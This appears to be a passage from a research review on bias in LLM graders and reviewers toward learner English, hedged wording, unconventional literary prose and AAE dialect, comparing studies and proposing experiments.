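The groups rank in almost the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The offset is more closely related to the general strength of a group's English than to geography. Hindi speakers do about as well as French speakers, and Arabic speakers do about as badly as Chinese speakers.

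An unbiased grader could produce this pattern, partly because a stronger group will tend to score higher within each band. If the human scores in each regional group follow a bell curve, the share of each group in each band implies averages of about 3.6 for the European group and 3.1 for the East Asian one. This difference within bands would then create gaps of about 0.02 points in the low band, 0.09 in the medium band and 0.13 in the high band. The gaps in Gemma's scores are much larger.

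Rater error would add to these gaps. When a writer from a strong group lands in the low band, it is more likely that the raters were too harsh, so an accurate second grader would tend to score that essay higher. If error made up 30% of the variation in human scores within each group, an accurate grader would show gaps of about 0.16, 0.21 and 0.24 points, which is most of what Gemma showed. The 30% is only an assumption, and if the raters were very reliable, most of the gap would need another explanation.

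But a biased grader could produce the same ordering. If Gemma marked down learners' errors more severely than the human raters did, the groups that made the most errors would lose the most. Gayed notes that the raw human scores, or a second human rating of some of the essays, could show whether Gemma is biased. Until someone obtains either, the gaps within bands are weak evidence of bias.

An earlier study gives somewhat stronger evidence that models score first-language groups differently. Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), in *Enhancing GPT-based automated essay scoring*, trained GPT-3.5 on 2,640 essays from the same TOEFL collection and tested it on 880 others by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. Gayed reports that the model gave all four groups higher scores than the human raters did, with the largest gap, 0.29 standard deviations, for the German speakers. It rated all four of the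 German speakers' low-band essays as medium.

This study compared the model's average score with the human average for each group of 220 essays. Random rater errors should largely cancel out, so they can't easily explain the extra points the model gave German speakers. Two models from different companies have now scored German speakers unusually high, so a quirk of one model is a less likely explanation. But both studies used the same essay collection, and something peculiar to its essays by German speakers could have affected both models.

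However, *Rating Short L2 Essays on the CEFR Scale with GPT-4* (Yancey and colleagues, 2023) found that bias in GPT-4's scores did not vary significantly with the writer's first language, according to *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025).

### Learners and native speakers in US schools

Everyone who wrote the TOEFL essays was a learner, so those essays can't show whether a model treats learners worse than native speakers. To compare the two groups, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o score 5,592 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 12, 561 of them by non-native speakers. In a separate session, they had GPT-4o predict from each essay whether its writer was a native speaker.

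Among students whose background GPT-4o had guessed correctly, its scores differed from the human scores by 0.21 points more for non-native speakers than for native speakers, on a scale from 1 to 6. Among the other students, its errors were slightly smaller for non-native speakers.

This result doesn't establish that the model penalizes learners when it recognizes them. Yang and colleagues report that the errors were larger, but not whether the scores were too high or too low. The non-native speakers whom GPT-4o recognized also probably wrote with more visible signs of a second language than those it missed, so the two sets of essays differed in more than the model's guess. And GPT-4o wasn't very good at guessing. It was right about 82% of the time on average, while answering "native" for every essay would have been right 90% of the time.

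The same uncertainty affects the evidence on younger children. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared model and human scores for 541 essays by third and fourth graders, many of them English learners. They measured agreement with an index on which 1 is perfect:

| Grader | English learners | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
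| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| PEG (an older scoring program) | 0.69 | 0.80 |

All four graders agreed less with the human raters on English learners' essays. Part of this gap could come from the agreement index, which tends to be lower for groups whose essays vary less in quality. Huang and Wilson found that being an English learner still explained about 1% to 1.6% of the variation in the language models' accuracy after they accounted for the human scores. These differences are small, and PEG had the widest gap in agreement, so a school that replaced PEG with a language model would not obviously make things worse for English learners.

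An earlier and better-known result concerns race. Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS, the organization that runs the TOEFL, had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by US students in grades 8 to 12. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, described their June 2024 draft. GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8 out of 6, compared with 3.7 from human raters. The gap was about 1.1 points for Asian American students, who averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the human raters, and about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students.

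These figures don't separate L2 writers from native speakers. Many Asian American students grew up speaking English, and many L2 writers belong to the other groups. The gap could also come from how rarely GPT-4o gave the top score, which has nothing to do with language background. Human raters gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave only three. A grader that almost never gives top scores will lower scores most for the group that earns them most often, and Asian American students had the highest average in the set. Johnson and Zhang gave GPT-4o no sample scores to calibrate against, which may have made the problem worse.

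The direction of such errors also depends on the grader. The Hechinger Report notes that e-rater, an older ETS program, tended to give TOEFL writers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human raters did. One possible reason is that some students had memorized well-structured paragraphs that only the human raters recognized as off topic.

### Research papers without errors

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models mark down non-native English when they review scientific papers, partly because human reviewers seem to do so. It held content fixed, which none of the studies of real essays can do, and it avoided the essay experiment's mixing of non-native phrasing with plain mistakes.

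The study used 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper twice. It was told to use a somewhat wider vocabulary and more varied stock phrases and sentence structures in the native-like version, and a narrower range of all three in the non-native-like version. Both versions had to be grammatical and fit for publication, and to keep the same claims, numbers and technical terms.

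The differences are slight. In the native-like version of one sentence, studying something "is no straightforward matter", while the other version begins "To study such effects in a systematic way is difficult". The second reads like the work of a fluent researcher who uses fewer idioms but doesn't drop articles.

Six models then reviewed each version of the papers separately and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10. The table shows how often each version got the higher rating, and the remaining cases were ties.

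| Reviewer model | Native-like higher | Non-native-like higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 | 24% | 19% |
| Qwen3 VL | 19% | 17% |
| GLM-4.7 | 37% | 34% |

No model had a statistically significant preference. Across the six models, the native-like version won about 25% of the time and the non-native-like version about 23%, and each model's average ratings for the two versions differed by at most about a tenth of a point. There could be a slight preference for native-like English, since five of the six models leaned that way, but it would be far too small to matter to most authors.

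A result like this can mean that the reviewers give no weight to the difference, or that the rewrites were too alike for any reviewer to tell apart. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested the second possibility by deliberately biasing the reviewers. They used a new prompt that put substantial weight on linguistic style and presentation but did not mention native or non-native English, and repeated the comparison on 126 of the papers. If the rewrites differed detectably, a reviewer given this prompt should prefer the native-like version.

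When told to care about style, four of the six models preferred the native-like version. GPT-5.5 scored it higher 6.8 times as often as it scored the other version higher. The ratio was 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.9 for Gemma 3 and 2.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These four models could distinguish the versions but gave them about the same overall rating under the normal prompt. Qwen3 VL and GLM-4.7 showed no significant preference even when told to care about style. Their original results are weaker evidence of fairness because they may not have detected the difference or followed the instruction.

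The scores for separate criteria fit this account. Under the normal prompt, four of the six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, more often gave the native-like version a higher mark for clarity, by ratios of 1.3 to 2.1. Marks for soundness, significance and evidence hardly differed between versions, so the preference for native-like English was largely limited to the criterion about writing.

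These results call for some caution, partly because the reviewers saw a lot of text that both versions shared. Claude Opus 5 left 57% of the sentences in the native-like versions and 67% in the non-native-like versions unchanged. The non-native-like English is also one model's attempt to follow a description from linguistics research, and real papers by L2 authors may depart further from native norms. A smaller test combined language and confidence. When both versions used confident wording, GPT-5.5 preferred the native-like version for 13% of papers and the non-native-like version for 4%. That was the only significant preference in 12 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce at least one nearly half the time.

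### Confident and hedged wording

The same experiment found a much stronger effect for how confidently a paper was written, which we might expect to matter less. Claude Opus 5 also rewrote each paper in a confident version and a hedged version. Hedges are words such as "may", "suggests" and "likely" that weaken a writer's commitment to a claim. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words and the confident versions had 0.8. The confident versions also had more boosters, words such as "clearly" and "certainly" that strengthen that commitment.

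The confident version won significantly more often than the hedged version with all six reviewers. The ratio of wins was 1.3 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 2.7 with GPT-5.5, 2.9 with GLM-4.7, 3.7 with Qwen3 VL, 6.0 with Gemma 3 and 7.0 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% of the papers crossed the acceptance threshold only in their confident version, and 2.8% only in their hedged version.

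Hedges seem to lower ratings more than a lack of boosters does. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues inserted hedges into the confident versions, ratings fell for all three models tested. Removing boosters lowered ratings significantly for only one of the three. Adding boosters to the hedged versions also lowered ratings, perhaps because a paper reads oddly when it uses "clearly" in one clause and "may" in the next.

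It is debatable whether this is a penalty in the sense used here. All six models gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness and evidence, even though the data, tables and equations stayed the same and wording alone can't improve either quality. But in one hedged version, the researchers "attempt to assess" something that they "evaluate" in the original, and a careful reader might reasonably infer that they were less sure of having succeeded. An automatic check of factual consistency also rated the hedged versions less faithful to the originals than any other rewrites. Some of the lost marks may therefore be a fair response to a weaker claim, though it is hard to believe that a fifth of the papers deserved to lose their place because of it.

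Confidence also mattered more than nativeness when the two conflicted. In the smaller test on 126 papers, all six models preferred the confident, non-native-like version more often than the hedged, native-like one, and the difference was significant for four of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the confident version for 24% of the papers and the hedged version for 4%.

This matters for L2 writers because native and non-native writers differ in how they express certainty, according to earlier linguistic research cited in the paper. A learner who was taught to write cautiously in academic English, and so puts "it seems that" before every finding, could lose marks from a grader that does not penalize non-native English as such. A learner who knows few hedges could gain marks.

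Such an effect can't have hidden much of a preference for native-like English in the main comparison. The native-like versions had slightly more hedges (2.3 per thousand words, against 1.5), but that difference of 0.8 is far smaller than the 12.8 between the hedged and confident versions.

### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation for why the essays lost marks and the research papers' ratings stayed flat is that the two experiments tested different kinds of L2 English. Jadhav and colleagues added errors and odd phrasing, while Macharla Vasu and colleagues narrowed the vocabulary and ruled out errors. The same grader could take marks off for misused articles but not for a shortage of idioms.

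The TOEFL results compare only learners, grouped by first language, whose essays human raters had placed in the same band. A grader could treat German and Korean speakers equally while penalizing both relative to native speakers, or it could favor one of the two groups while scoring learners as a whole no lower than native speakers.

But the texts and graders differed as well. A reviewer can assess a research paper's methods and results whatever the prose is like, while a short essay on a social topic has little to assess besides its prose. Research papers may therefore be closer to the math answers, where content was easy to check and deductions were small. A reviewer that ignores plain English in a paper about neural networks might not ignore it in a personal essay.

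The models in the essay experiment are also older than the ones that reviewed the papers. Newer models may have become better at separating content from language, but the two experiments have no model in common, so comparing them can't show whether this happened. The newer models still disagree widely, for example in how they react to hedging, so a finding about one is poor evidence about another.

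A small experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could write three versions of each essay in a set of short essays. One would have typical learner errors, one would be in correct but plain English, and one would be in polished English. Both the older and the newer models would then score all three. If the newer models deducted a point for the errors and nothing for the plain version, the kind of English would explain most of the disagreement. If they deducted nothing for either, the models would have improved. If they marked down even the plain version, the flat ratings for research papers would be due more to the papers than to the reviewers' fairness.

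## Scores for deliberately unconventional literary prose

A novelist who leaves out a comma may have improved the sentence, so researchers studying fiction can't assume, as they could with learner English, that the polished version of a text is at least as good as the original. Few experiments on fiction compare two versions of the same passage. Most compare stories by people with stories by machines, or plain writing with elaborate writing, so we have to infer what the results imply about unconventional style.

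Model graders may penalise deliberate departures from convention, such as fragments, missing punctuation or a narrator who speaks in dialect. They may also score machine-written prose above human prose, or ornate prose above plain prose, but neither tendency implies a penalty for unconventional writing. Most human stories are conventional, so a grader could favour machine-written ones without penalising fragments. Ornate prose can follow or break the rules of grammar.

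### Stories by people and by machines

The most detailed evidence for a preference for machine prose comes from *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026). The study used 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and 100 written by models, 20 each from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. A group of 115 people gave 441 sets of ratings, about two per story. Llama 3.3, prompted to act as a judge, rated the same stories. Nobody told the people or the model who had written each story.

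Both scored 11 dimensions of creativity from 1 to 5. Llama scored each dimension in a separate session, so that a high score for fluency wouldn't influence its score for originality. The table shows how much higher the AI stories scored than the human ones.

| Dimension | AI lead, human readers | AI lead, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Effectiveness | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Elaboration | 0.37 | 0.14 |
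| Fluency | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Flexibility | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Originality | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Usefulness | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Value | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Overall creativity | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Only the leads in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant in the human readers' scores, while all 11 were significant in Llama's. The average lead was 0.14 points with the readers and 0.40 with Llama, so Llama marked the human stories down by about a quarter of a point more than people did. That figure is rough, because each of the readers' leads has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point.

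Llama would probably have favored the AI stories by more on a longer scale. It gave every AI story the maximum score of 5 on six dimensions, including originality and overall creativity. The human stories averaged 4.90 for creativity, so the AI stories' lead there was small, but only because Llama gave almost every story full marks.

Llama also ranked the human stories differently from the readers. On a rank correlation from −1 to 1, their agreement was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The average of two readers' opinions is a noisy target, so even an excellent judge would have scored fairly low. But noise affects every dimension, and Llama did noticeably better on elaboration than on surprise. Elaboration depends a lot on the amount of detail.

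Another result is more relevant to unconventional style. Llama gave lower scores to stories it found harder to predict on all 11 dimensions, including originality and novelty, where unpredictability might be expected to help. The pattern also appeared among the human-written stories alone, but not among the AI-written ones. However, the human readers also showed a weak tendency to score less predictable stories lower, so some of these stories may simply have been hard to follow.

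Tutone and colleagues describe the result as self-preference, but Llama was not one of the five writing models. It preferred machine prose in general, or a common feature of it, such as clean grammar. The two sets of stories were also written from different prompts.

The human ratings are a weak benchmark for prose style in particular. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native speakers of Italian, and they could read each story in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who chose Italian read them in machine translation. Such a translation may well replace fragments and dialect with standard prose, and this may be part of the reason readers found the two sets similar.

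Other experiments find no preference for machine prose, or a preference for human prose. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 retell the anecdote in the same styles. Thirteen models then chose which of the two versions better matched the named style. Without authorship labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time, while human participants chose it 55.3% of the time.

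The models chose GPT-4's version only 29.8% of the time when it was correctly labeled as AI-written, but 64.1% of the time when the labels were swapped so that it appeared to be human. Models penalize text labeled as AI-written, correctly or not, more than people do.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, used a model-based evaluation that ranked canonical fiction above pulp fiction, and pulp fiction above fiction by language models. The effect sizes were above 2.4 for cultural critique and philosophical depth, and 1.68 for emotional representation. However, a model may recognise canonical fiction and score it on its reputation rather than its text.

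The results differ at least partly because the studies compared machine writing with different human writers. Machine stories beat posts on a Reddit forum, roughly tied with Queneau and lost to canonical works. A grader that favored polish and prestige, regardless of who or what wrote the text, could produce all of these results. None of them isolates the effect of unconventional style. Queneau's exercises are highly unconventional, yet the models showed no overall preference for the machine's more conventional versions.

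### Ornate prose and nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested more directly whether models give ornate prose higher scores. He began with a plain scene: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. He asked OpenAI's models to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10. AFP's March 2026 report, published in The Star as *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

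The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. One of the most extreme versions, which began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void", still scored highly.

Surprisingly, the models' ratings stayed high after the text had stopped making sense. A preference for a moderately atmospheric version would not be surprising, since the original is flat enough that many readers would prefer that version too. AFP's report gives no scores, so we can't tell how strong the preference was, or whether the ornate versions that made sense scored even higher than the nonsense.

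This is evidence that graders do not simply prefer conventional prose. Heilig's plain scene has three complete sentences, common words and correct punctuation. The nonsense has no article before "cryptographic hash" and ends with a fragment about photons whispering prayers. A grader that penalized every departure from edited English would have preferred the plain scene. Essays with missing articles and similar errors lost marks in the experiment of Jadhav and colleagues, but the same kind of omission did not visibly lower the score in Heilig's experiment when it came with a word like "eschaton".

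A likely explanation is that the models have learned which features tend to appear in literary writing and reward them even when the sentence is meaningless. Such a grader would reward familiar literary departures from convention, such as rare words and bodily metaphors. It might give no credit for less obvious ones, such as a narrator who repeats the same plain sentence because she can't get past it.

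The comparisons by Haverals and Martin include clearer cases of a model crediting a text with a quality it lacks. One of Queneau's exercises is a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". Wright's translation never uses the letter. GPT-4's version uses it nine times, yet GPT-4o Mini praised that version for "effectively omitting" the letter. When the labels said a human had written GPT-4's version, the models chose it 63.9% of the time, compared with 28.9% under correct labels. The same change of label made people less likely to choose it.

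Heilig's nonsense also changed how the models assessed an argument when he added it to the text, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. After he published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. If so, his later results may understate the effect for phrases that OpenAI hadn't seen. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge told AFP that people may not be so different from the models. Readers sometimes admire prose that they don't understand, but AFP's report mentions no human ratings to compare with the models'.

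Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) offer indirect support in *Style over Story*. They gave six models 200 story constraints, divided equally among style, events, characters and setting, and had the models choose 20. The models chose style constraints 1.78 times as often as event constraints, which works out at about seven style constraints out of 20, compared with five in an even split. When told to be creative, the models chose the same share of style constraints but shifted other choices towards surreal or otherwise unrealistic settings. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models treat surface unusualness as a sign of creativity. However, the models were choosing constraints rather than grading stories, and a style constraint can require plain prose.

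Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, tested how removing ornament from literary prose affects its scores. He chose passages from *Beloved*, *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, *Mrs Dalloway*, *The Great Gatsby* and *1984*, and altered each by hand in six ways. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored every version out of 10 five times. A second reasoning model, Alibaba's QwQ, scored them once.

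| Change to the passage | Average loss, DeepSeek R1 | Average loss, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Plainer words | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Imagery removed | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Uniform short sentences | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Neutral voice | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Simpler or fragmented sentences | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| All of these together | 5.6 | 3.8 |

Removing the imagery and the rarer words lowered scores the least of any edit, which suggests that graders were not mainly rewarding ornament. Replacing "spiteful" with "mean" and "venom" with "anger" in the opening of *Beloved* lowered DeepSeek's score by about half a point. Yet its written reasoning often included praise for the "precise vocabulary" of good prose, so its stated reasons are a poor guide to how it scores.

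The passages' fame may have raised these scores. In a separate test on 30 texts, DeepSeek's reasoning included the name of the author or the work for four of the five literary passages. Those four averaged 9.5 out of 10, and the fifth, by James Baldwin, got 8. Fame may also have raised the scores of edited passages, since a passage from *Beloved* is still recognisable with a few plainer words.

Moëll also wrote new passages in the style of the five literary authors, on subjects none of them had written about. The originals averaged 9.3 over five runs and the imitations 7.8. The imitation of Toni Morrison, full of personification and gothic menace, still scored 9.0. The imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro, whose own prose is quiet and plain, fell to 5.8, and DeepSeek usually classed it as news writing. Plain literary prose may need a famous name to score well, or the Ishiguro imitation may have been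 the weakest of the five.

Heilig and Moëll may both be right. Adding literary-sounding words to a bare scene might raise its score a lot, while removing a few from a masterpiece might hardly lower its score, since much else still marks the passage as literary. They also tested different models. There is fairly good evidence that ornament can inflate a grader's score, but only weak evidence that prose needs ornament to score well.

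### Departures from convention

Moëll also tested neutral-voice rewrites, which made the passages more conventional. DeepSeek's score fell by 5.7 points for *Mrs Dalloway*, which follows its characters' thoughts as they come, and by 0.4 for *1984*, where the voice is already fairly neutral. If DeepSeek preferred conventional prose, the rewrites should have scored at least as high as the originals.

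Morrison's *Beloved* opens with "124 was spiteful. Full of a baby's venom." The first sentence gives a house number a human temper, and the second is a fragment. The neutral version reads "The house at 124 was haunted. It had a malevolent presence." Both sentences are now complete and grammatical, but the passage scored 1.7 points lower on average than the original. DeepSeek scored the original higher.

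Recognition can't easily explain the whole 5.7-point loss. In Moëll's first run, the imitation of Virginia Woolf scored two points below Woolf's own prose. Even if lost recognition caused that entire difference, more than three points would remain unexplained. But a neutral rewrite can also be dull, and Moëll set out to damage the passages. A skilled editor's version of *Mrs Dalloway* in good conventional prose might have lost fewer points, or none.

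Simplifying and fragmenting sentences was the most damaging single change with DeepSeek, and *The Great Gatsby* lost 6.2 points. This seems to point the other way, but most readers would probably mark the altered passage down too, because F. Scott Fitzgerald built the original on long, balanced sentences and chopping them up serves no purpose in the story. The alteration also combined simpler sentences with broken ones, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from fragments.

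The results of the 30-text test are similarly ambiguous. Posts from the anonymous forum 4chan ignore the norms of edited prose at least as thoroughly as Woolf does, and DeepSeek scored them more than five points below the literary group for craft. News writing, which is correct and clear, got only about 6 out of 10. Moëll concludes from the model's reasoning that DeepSeek gives more weight to intention than to correctness. That would be a good principle for grading unconventional fiction if the model can detect intention in a text by an author it doesn't recognize. The test can't show whether it can, because fame, genre and quality all change together across the six tiers, from Nobel laureates to 4chan.

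One of Queneau's exercises is slight evidence that models penalize unconventional prose. His science fiction version invents an alien vocabulary, with words like "vrxtz", while GPT-4's tamer version moves the bus passenger to a space shuttle and changes little else. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in 30 of 38 cases, and people chose it in 15 of 30. However, the 38 cases are repeated answers from 13 models, and Haverals and Martin chose this exercise as an illustration. Across all 30 styles, the models chose GPT-4's versions less often than people did.

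A direct test would alter one feature of a literary passage, such as its punctuation, fragments, repetition or dialect, and compare a model's scores for both versions with those of skilled readers. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to do this. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) uses similar materials. It removes the punctuation from one version of a passage from *Oliver Twist*, removes the capital letters from another and shuffles the words in a third. But it studies what models understand about an author's style and doesn't have them score the quality of each version.

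Such a test would have to work in both directions, with researchers rewriting good fragmentary stories in full sentences and breaking good conventional stories into fragments. A grader that could distinguish deliberate fragments from damaged prose would score the original higher each time. A grader biased against fragments would always score the full sentences higher, and one that treated any oddness as artistic would score the fragments higher. Moëll's alterations mostly damaged the originals, so a grader that favoured the originals would often give the same scores as one that favoured well-formed prose. The stories should also be unpublished, so that no model can recognise them.

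### Which readers set the standard

Moëll collected no human scores, so we don't know whether readers would also take 5.7 points off a neutral *Mrs Dalloway*. Human scores would raise another problem, because readers disagree about literary quality, and some of the disagreement is systematic.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) combined five collections of stories that people had already rated, totalling 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, vocabulary variety and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and recorded which features the predictions relied on.

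The readers fell into two groups, one mainly of lay readers and the other mainly of critics and writers, with literature students split between them. The first group's preferences depended more on sentence complexity, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading, while the second group's depended more on range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and shifts in feeling. The stories that experts favoured also had weaker links between neighbouring sentences, which may mean that experts are more willing to follow abrupt transitions.

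Readers' preference for machine-written texts varied enormously between collections:

| Readers | Human texts | Machine texts | Preferred the machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Synopses by average writers | Synopses by a small model | 57.6% |
| Literature students | Stories by writing students | Stories by 12 models | 23.0% |
| Literary experts | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | Synopses by GPT-4 | 13.1% |
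| Critics and writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | Stories by three models | 2.2% |

Expertise can't explain the whole range of results, since the experts read much better human writing. The business students never saw a *New Yorker* story, and might have preferred it if they had. The same problem affects the two groups of readers, since people who rated the same texts may resemble one another partly because of what they read. The cleanest way to separate the effect of expertise from that of the texts would be to give lay and expert readers the same stories.

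Still, if experts and lay readers differ even half as much as Marco and colleagues suggest, there is no single correct score to judge a grader against. Averaging the two groups' scores can hide this disagreement. Suppose that experts score a passage written in sentence fragments one point above its standard version, and lay readers score it one point below. The average difference is zero, so a grader that scored both versions the same would match the average but agree with neither group.

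A range is more useful. With those two groups, a grader whose gap is between −1 and 1 matches some plausible set of readers, and which readers it should match depends on whom the writing is for. A grader that scores the standard version three points higher matches neither group, and we can call the excess a penalty without first deciding what good prose is. The 115 readers in the study by Tutone and colleagues included professors, students and people outside universities, but each story received about two ratings, too few to set a separate benchmark for each kind of reader.

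### A narrator who speaks in dialect

These disagreements are sharper for dialect narration, because readers also differ in whether they know the dialect. Haverals and Martin included several dialect exercises, and the Cockney one produced some of their largest effects. Wright respells nearly everything to suggest a London accent, as in "ve most funniest look'n' geezer". GPT-4 mostly keeps standard spelling and adds slang such as "bloke" and "knickers in a twist". Fiction writers have long used both methods.

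The models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 cases when the labels were correct and in 35 of 39 when the labels were swapped. People's choices moved by only 11.6 percentage points. The models' stated reasons also changed. With correct labels, Claude 3.5 Haiku praised Wright's "deep commitment" to the accent. When her text was labeled as machine-written, Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible" and Qwen 2.5 called it "caricatured".

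The experiment tested which text was judged more Cockney when labels attributed the texts to humans or machines, so it did not measure judgments of quality or the effect of a writer's fame. But it shows that the verdict depended little on the wording of the texts. A model can describe the same respelled sentence as authentic or as a caricature, and either description would sound reasonable in a grading report. A grader's explanation is therefore weak evidence that it has judged the dialect fairly.

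A rubric can cause trouble even when the grader applies each line of it consistently. Here is an invented passage with a narrator who speaks AAE:

> Miss Opal be sitting on that porch before the streetlights go off. She don't wave at nobody. She been knew my mama was sick, and she ain't told me nothing. This morning she not out there, and it's a cup on the rail still warm.

A standard version might read:

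> Miss Opal is usually sitting on that porch before the streetlights go off. She doesn't wave at anybody. She had known for a long time that my mother was sick, and she hadn't told me anything. This morning she isn't out there, and there is a cup on the rail, still warm.

The first version conveys part of the story through its grammar. "Be sitting" means that the old woman habitually sits there, and "she not out there" means that she is absent on this one morning. "Been knew", with the stress on "been", means that she has known for a long time, and "been" also expresses the narrator's resentment. The standard version needs "usually" and "for a long time" to give the same facts, and its narrator sounds like someone giving a statement.

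Now suppose that a rubric gives ten points for correct grammar and ten for a distinctive narrative voice. By the rules of SAE, the first version has about eight errors in four sentences. A grader might produce these scores:

| Criterion | Standard version | AAE version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, by SAE rules | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Voice | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 3 |

The same features earn the first version four more points than the second for voice but seven fewer for grammar, so it loses overall despite its better voice. If the grader applied the rules of AAE to an AAE narrator, the first version would score 10 for grammar and win by 19 to 15.

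The weights decide the outcome. If grammar makes up a share w of the grade and voice makes up the rest, then

gap = 7w − 4(1 − w) = 11w − 4

The gap is zero when w is 4/11, or about 36%. If grammar's share is larger, the standard version scores higher. A prompted judge that gives one overall score has no stated weights, so nobody can check whether it gives grammar more or less than that share.

A grader that has just counted eight errors might also label the narration careless and lower the voice score from 9 to 6. The total gap would then double from 3 points to 6, and the whole increase would come from the voice score.

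An SAE grammar score also doesn't distinguish a writer who controls the dialect from one who is guessing. A reader who knows AAE will accept "This morning she not out there" but hear a mistake in "This morning she don't be out there", because "don't be" denies a habit and the narrator means a single morning. Both sentences are wrong by SAE rules, so both writers lose the same marks.

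## Why a grader might score these texts lower

An explanation of the score gaps also has to explain why some experiments found none. Reward models scored AAE lower when programs had written it, but did not agree on a preference when people had written it. Two prompted judges scored essays with non-native phrasing about a point lower, while six newer ones gave research papers in plainer English about the same scores as polished versions.

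A grader might score these texts lower for any of four reasons. It may give lower scores to text it finds hard to predict. It may have learned from people who marked such writing down. Its rubric may reward qualities, such as polish, that favor standard prose. Or it may have a slight preference for standard prose that grows when it compares two texts. More than one of these could affect the same grader, but each would lead to different results, so the experiments can help tell them apart.

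### Text that is hard to predict

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Cross-entropy* measures how badly the model predicts a text. For each token, we take the probability p that the model gave it and calculate −ln p, which is larger for less expected tokens. The cross-entropy is the average of these values:

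cross-entropy = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / n

The unit is the nat. A token the model was certain of contributes 0 nats, one the model gave a 50% chance contributes 0.69, and one it gave a 1% chance contributes 4.61.

Here are some invented probabilities for what follows "They" in two sentences:

| Token | "They are late." | "They late." |
|---|---|---|
| are | 20% (1.61 nats) | (absent) |
| late | 2% (3.91 nats) | 0.05% (7.60 nats) |
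| full stop | 40% (0.92 nats) | 30% (1.20 nats) |
| Average | 2.15 nats | 4.40 nats |

The AAE sentence has the higher cross-entropy because "late" is less expected right after "They" and because there is no "are", an easily predicted word that lowers the average for the standard sentence.

Developers build graders from models that first learned to predict text, so a grader's scores could depend on cross-entropy, which measures how hard a text is for the model to predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites an earlier finding that judges give higher scores than human raters do to text that is easier for the judges to predict. If this explained the gaps, AAE, learner errors and unusual literary prose would all lose marks simply because they differ from most of the text that models learn from.

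AAE is harder for models to predict. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, measured the cross-entropy of 1,200 reasoning problems, each in an SAE and an AAE version, under nine base models (models trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants). Cross-entropy was higher for the AAE versions under all nine models. The gap ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 nats per token and averaged about 0.56, which means the models typically gave the next token about 57% as much probability in AAE as in SAE.

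The models seem to capture the meaning of AAE text. On a scale where identical texts score 1, a model that measures similarity of meaning gave AAE tweets and their standard translations an average of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated documents. The main problem is also not that models split AAE words into more tokens. Yang found only 0.07 more tokens per word in AAE, and when nine assistant models had to read the problems letter by letter, they were still less certain about what came next in the AAE version of 93% of the pairs.

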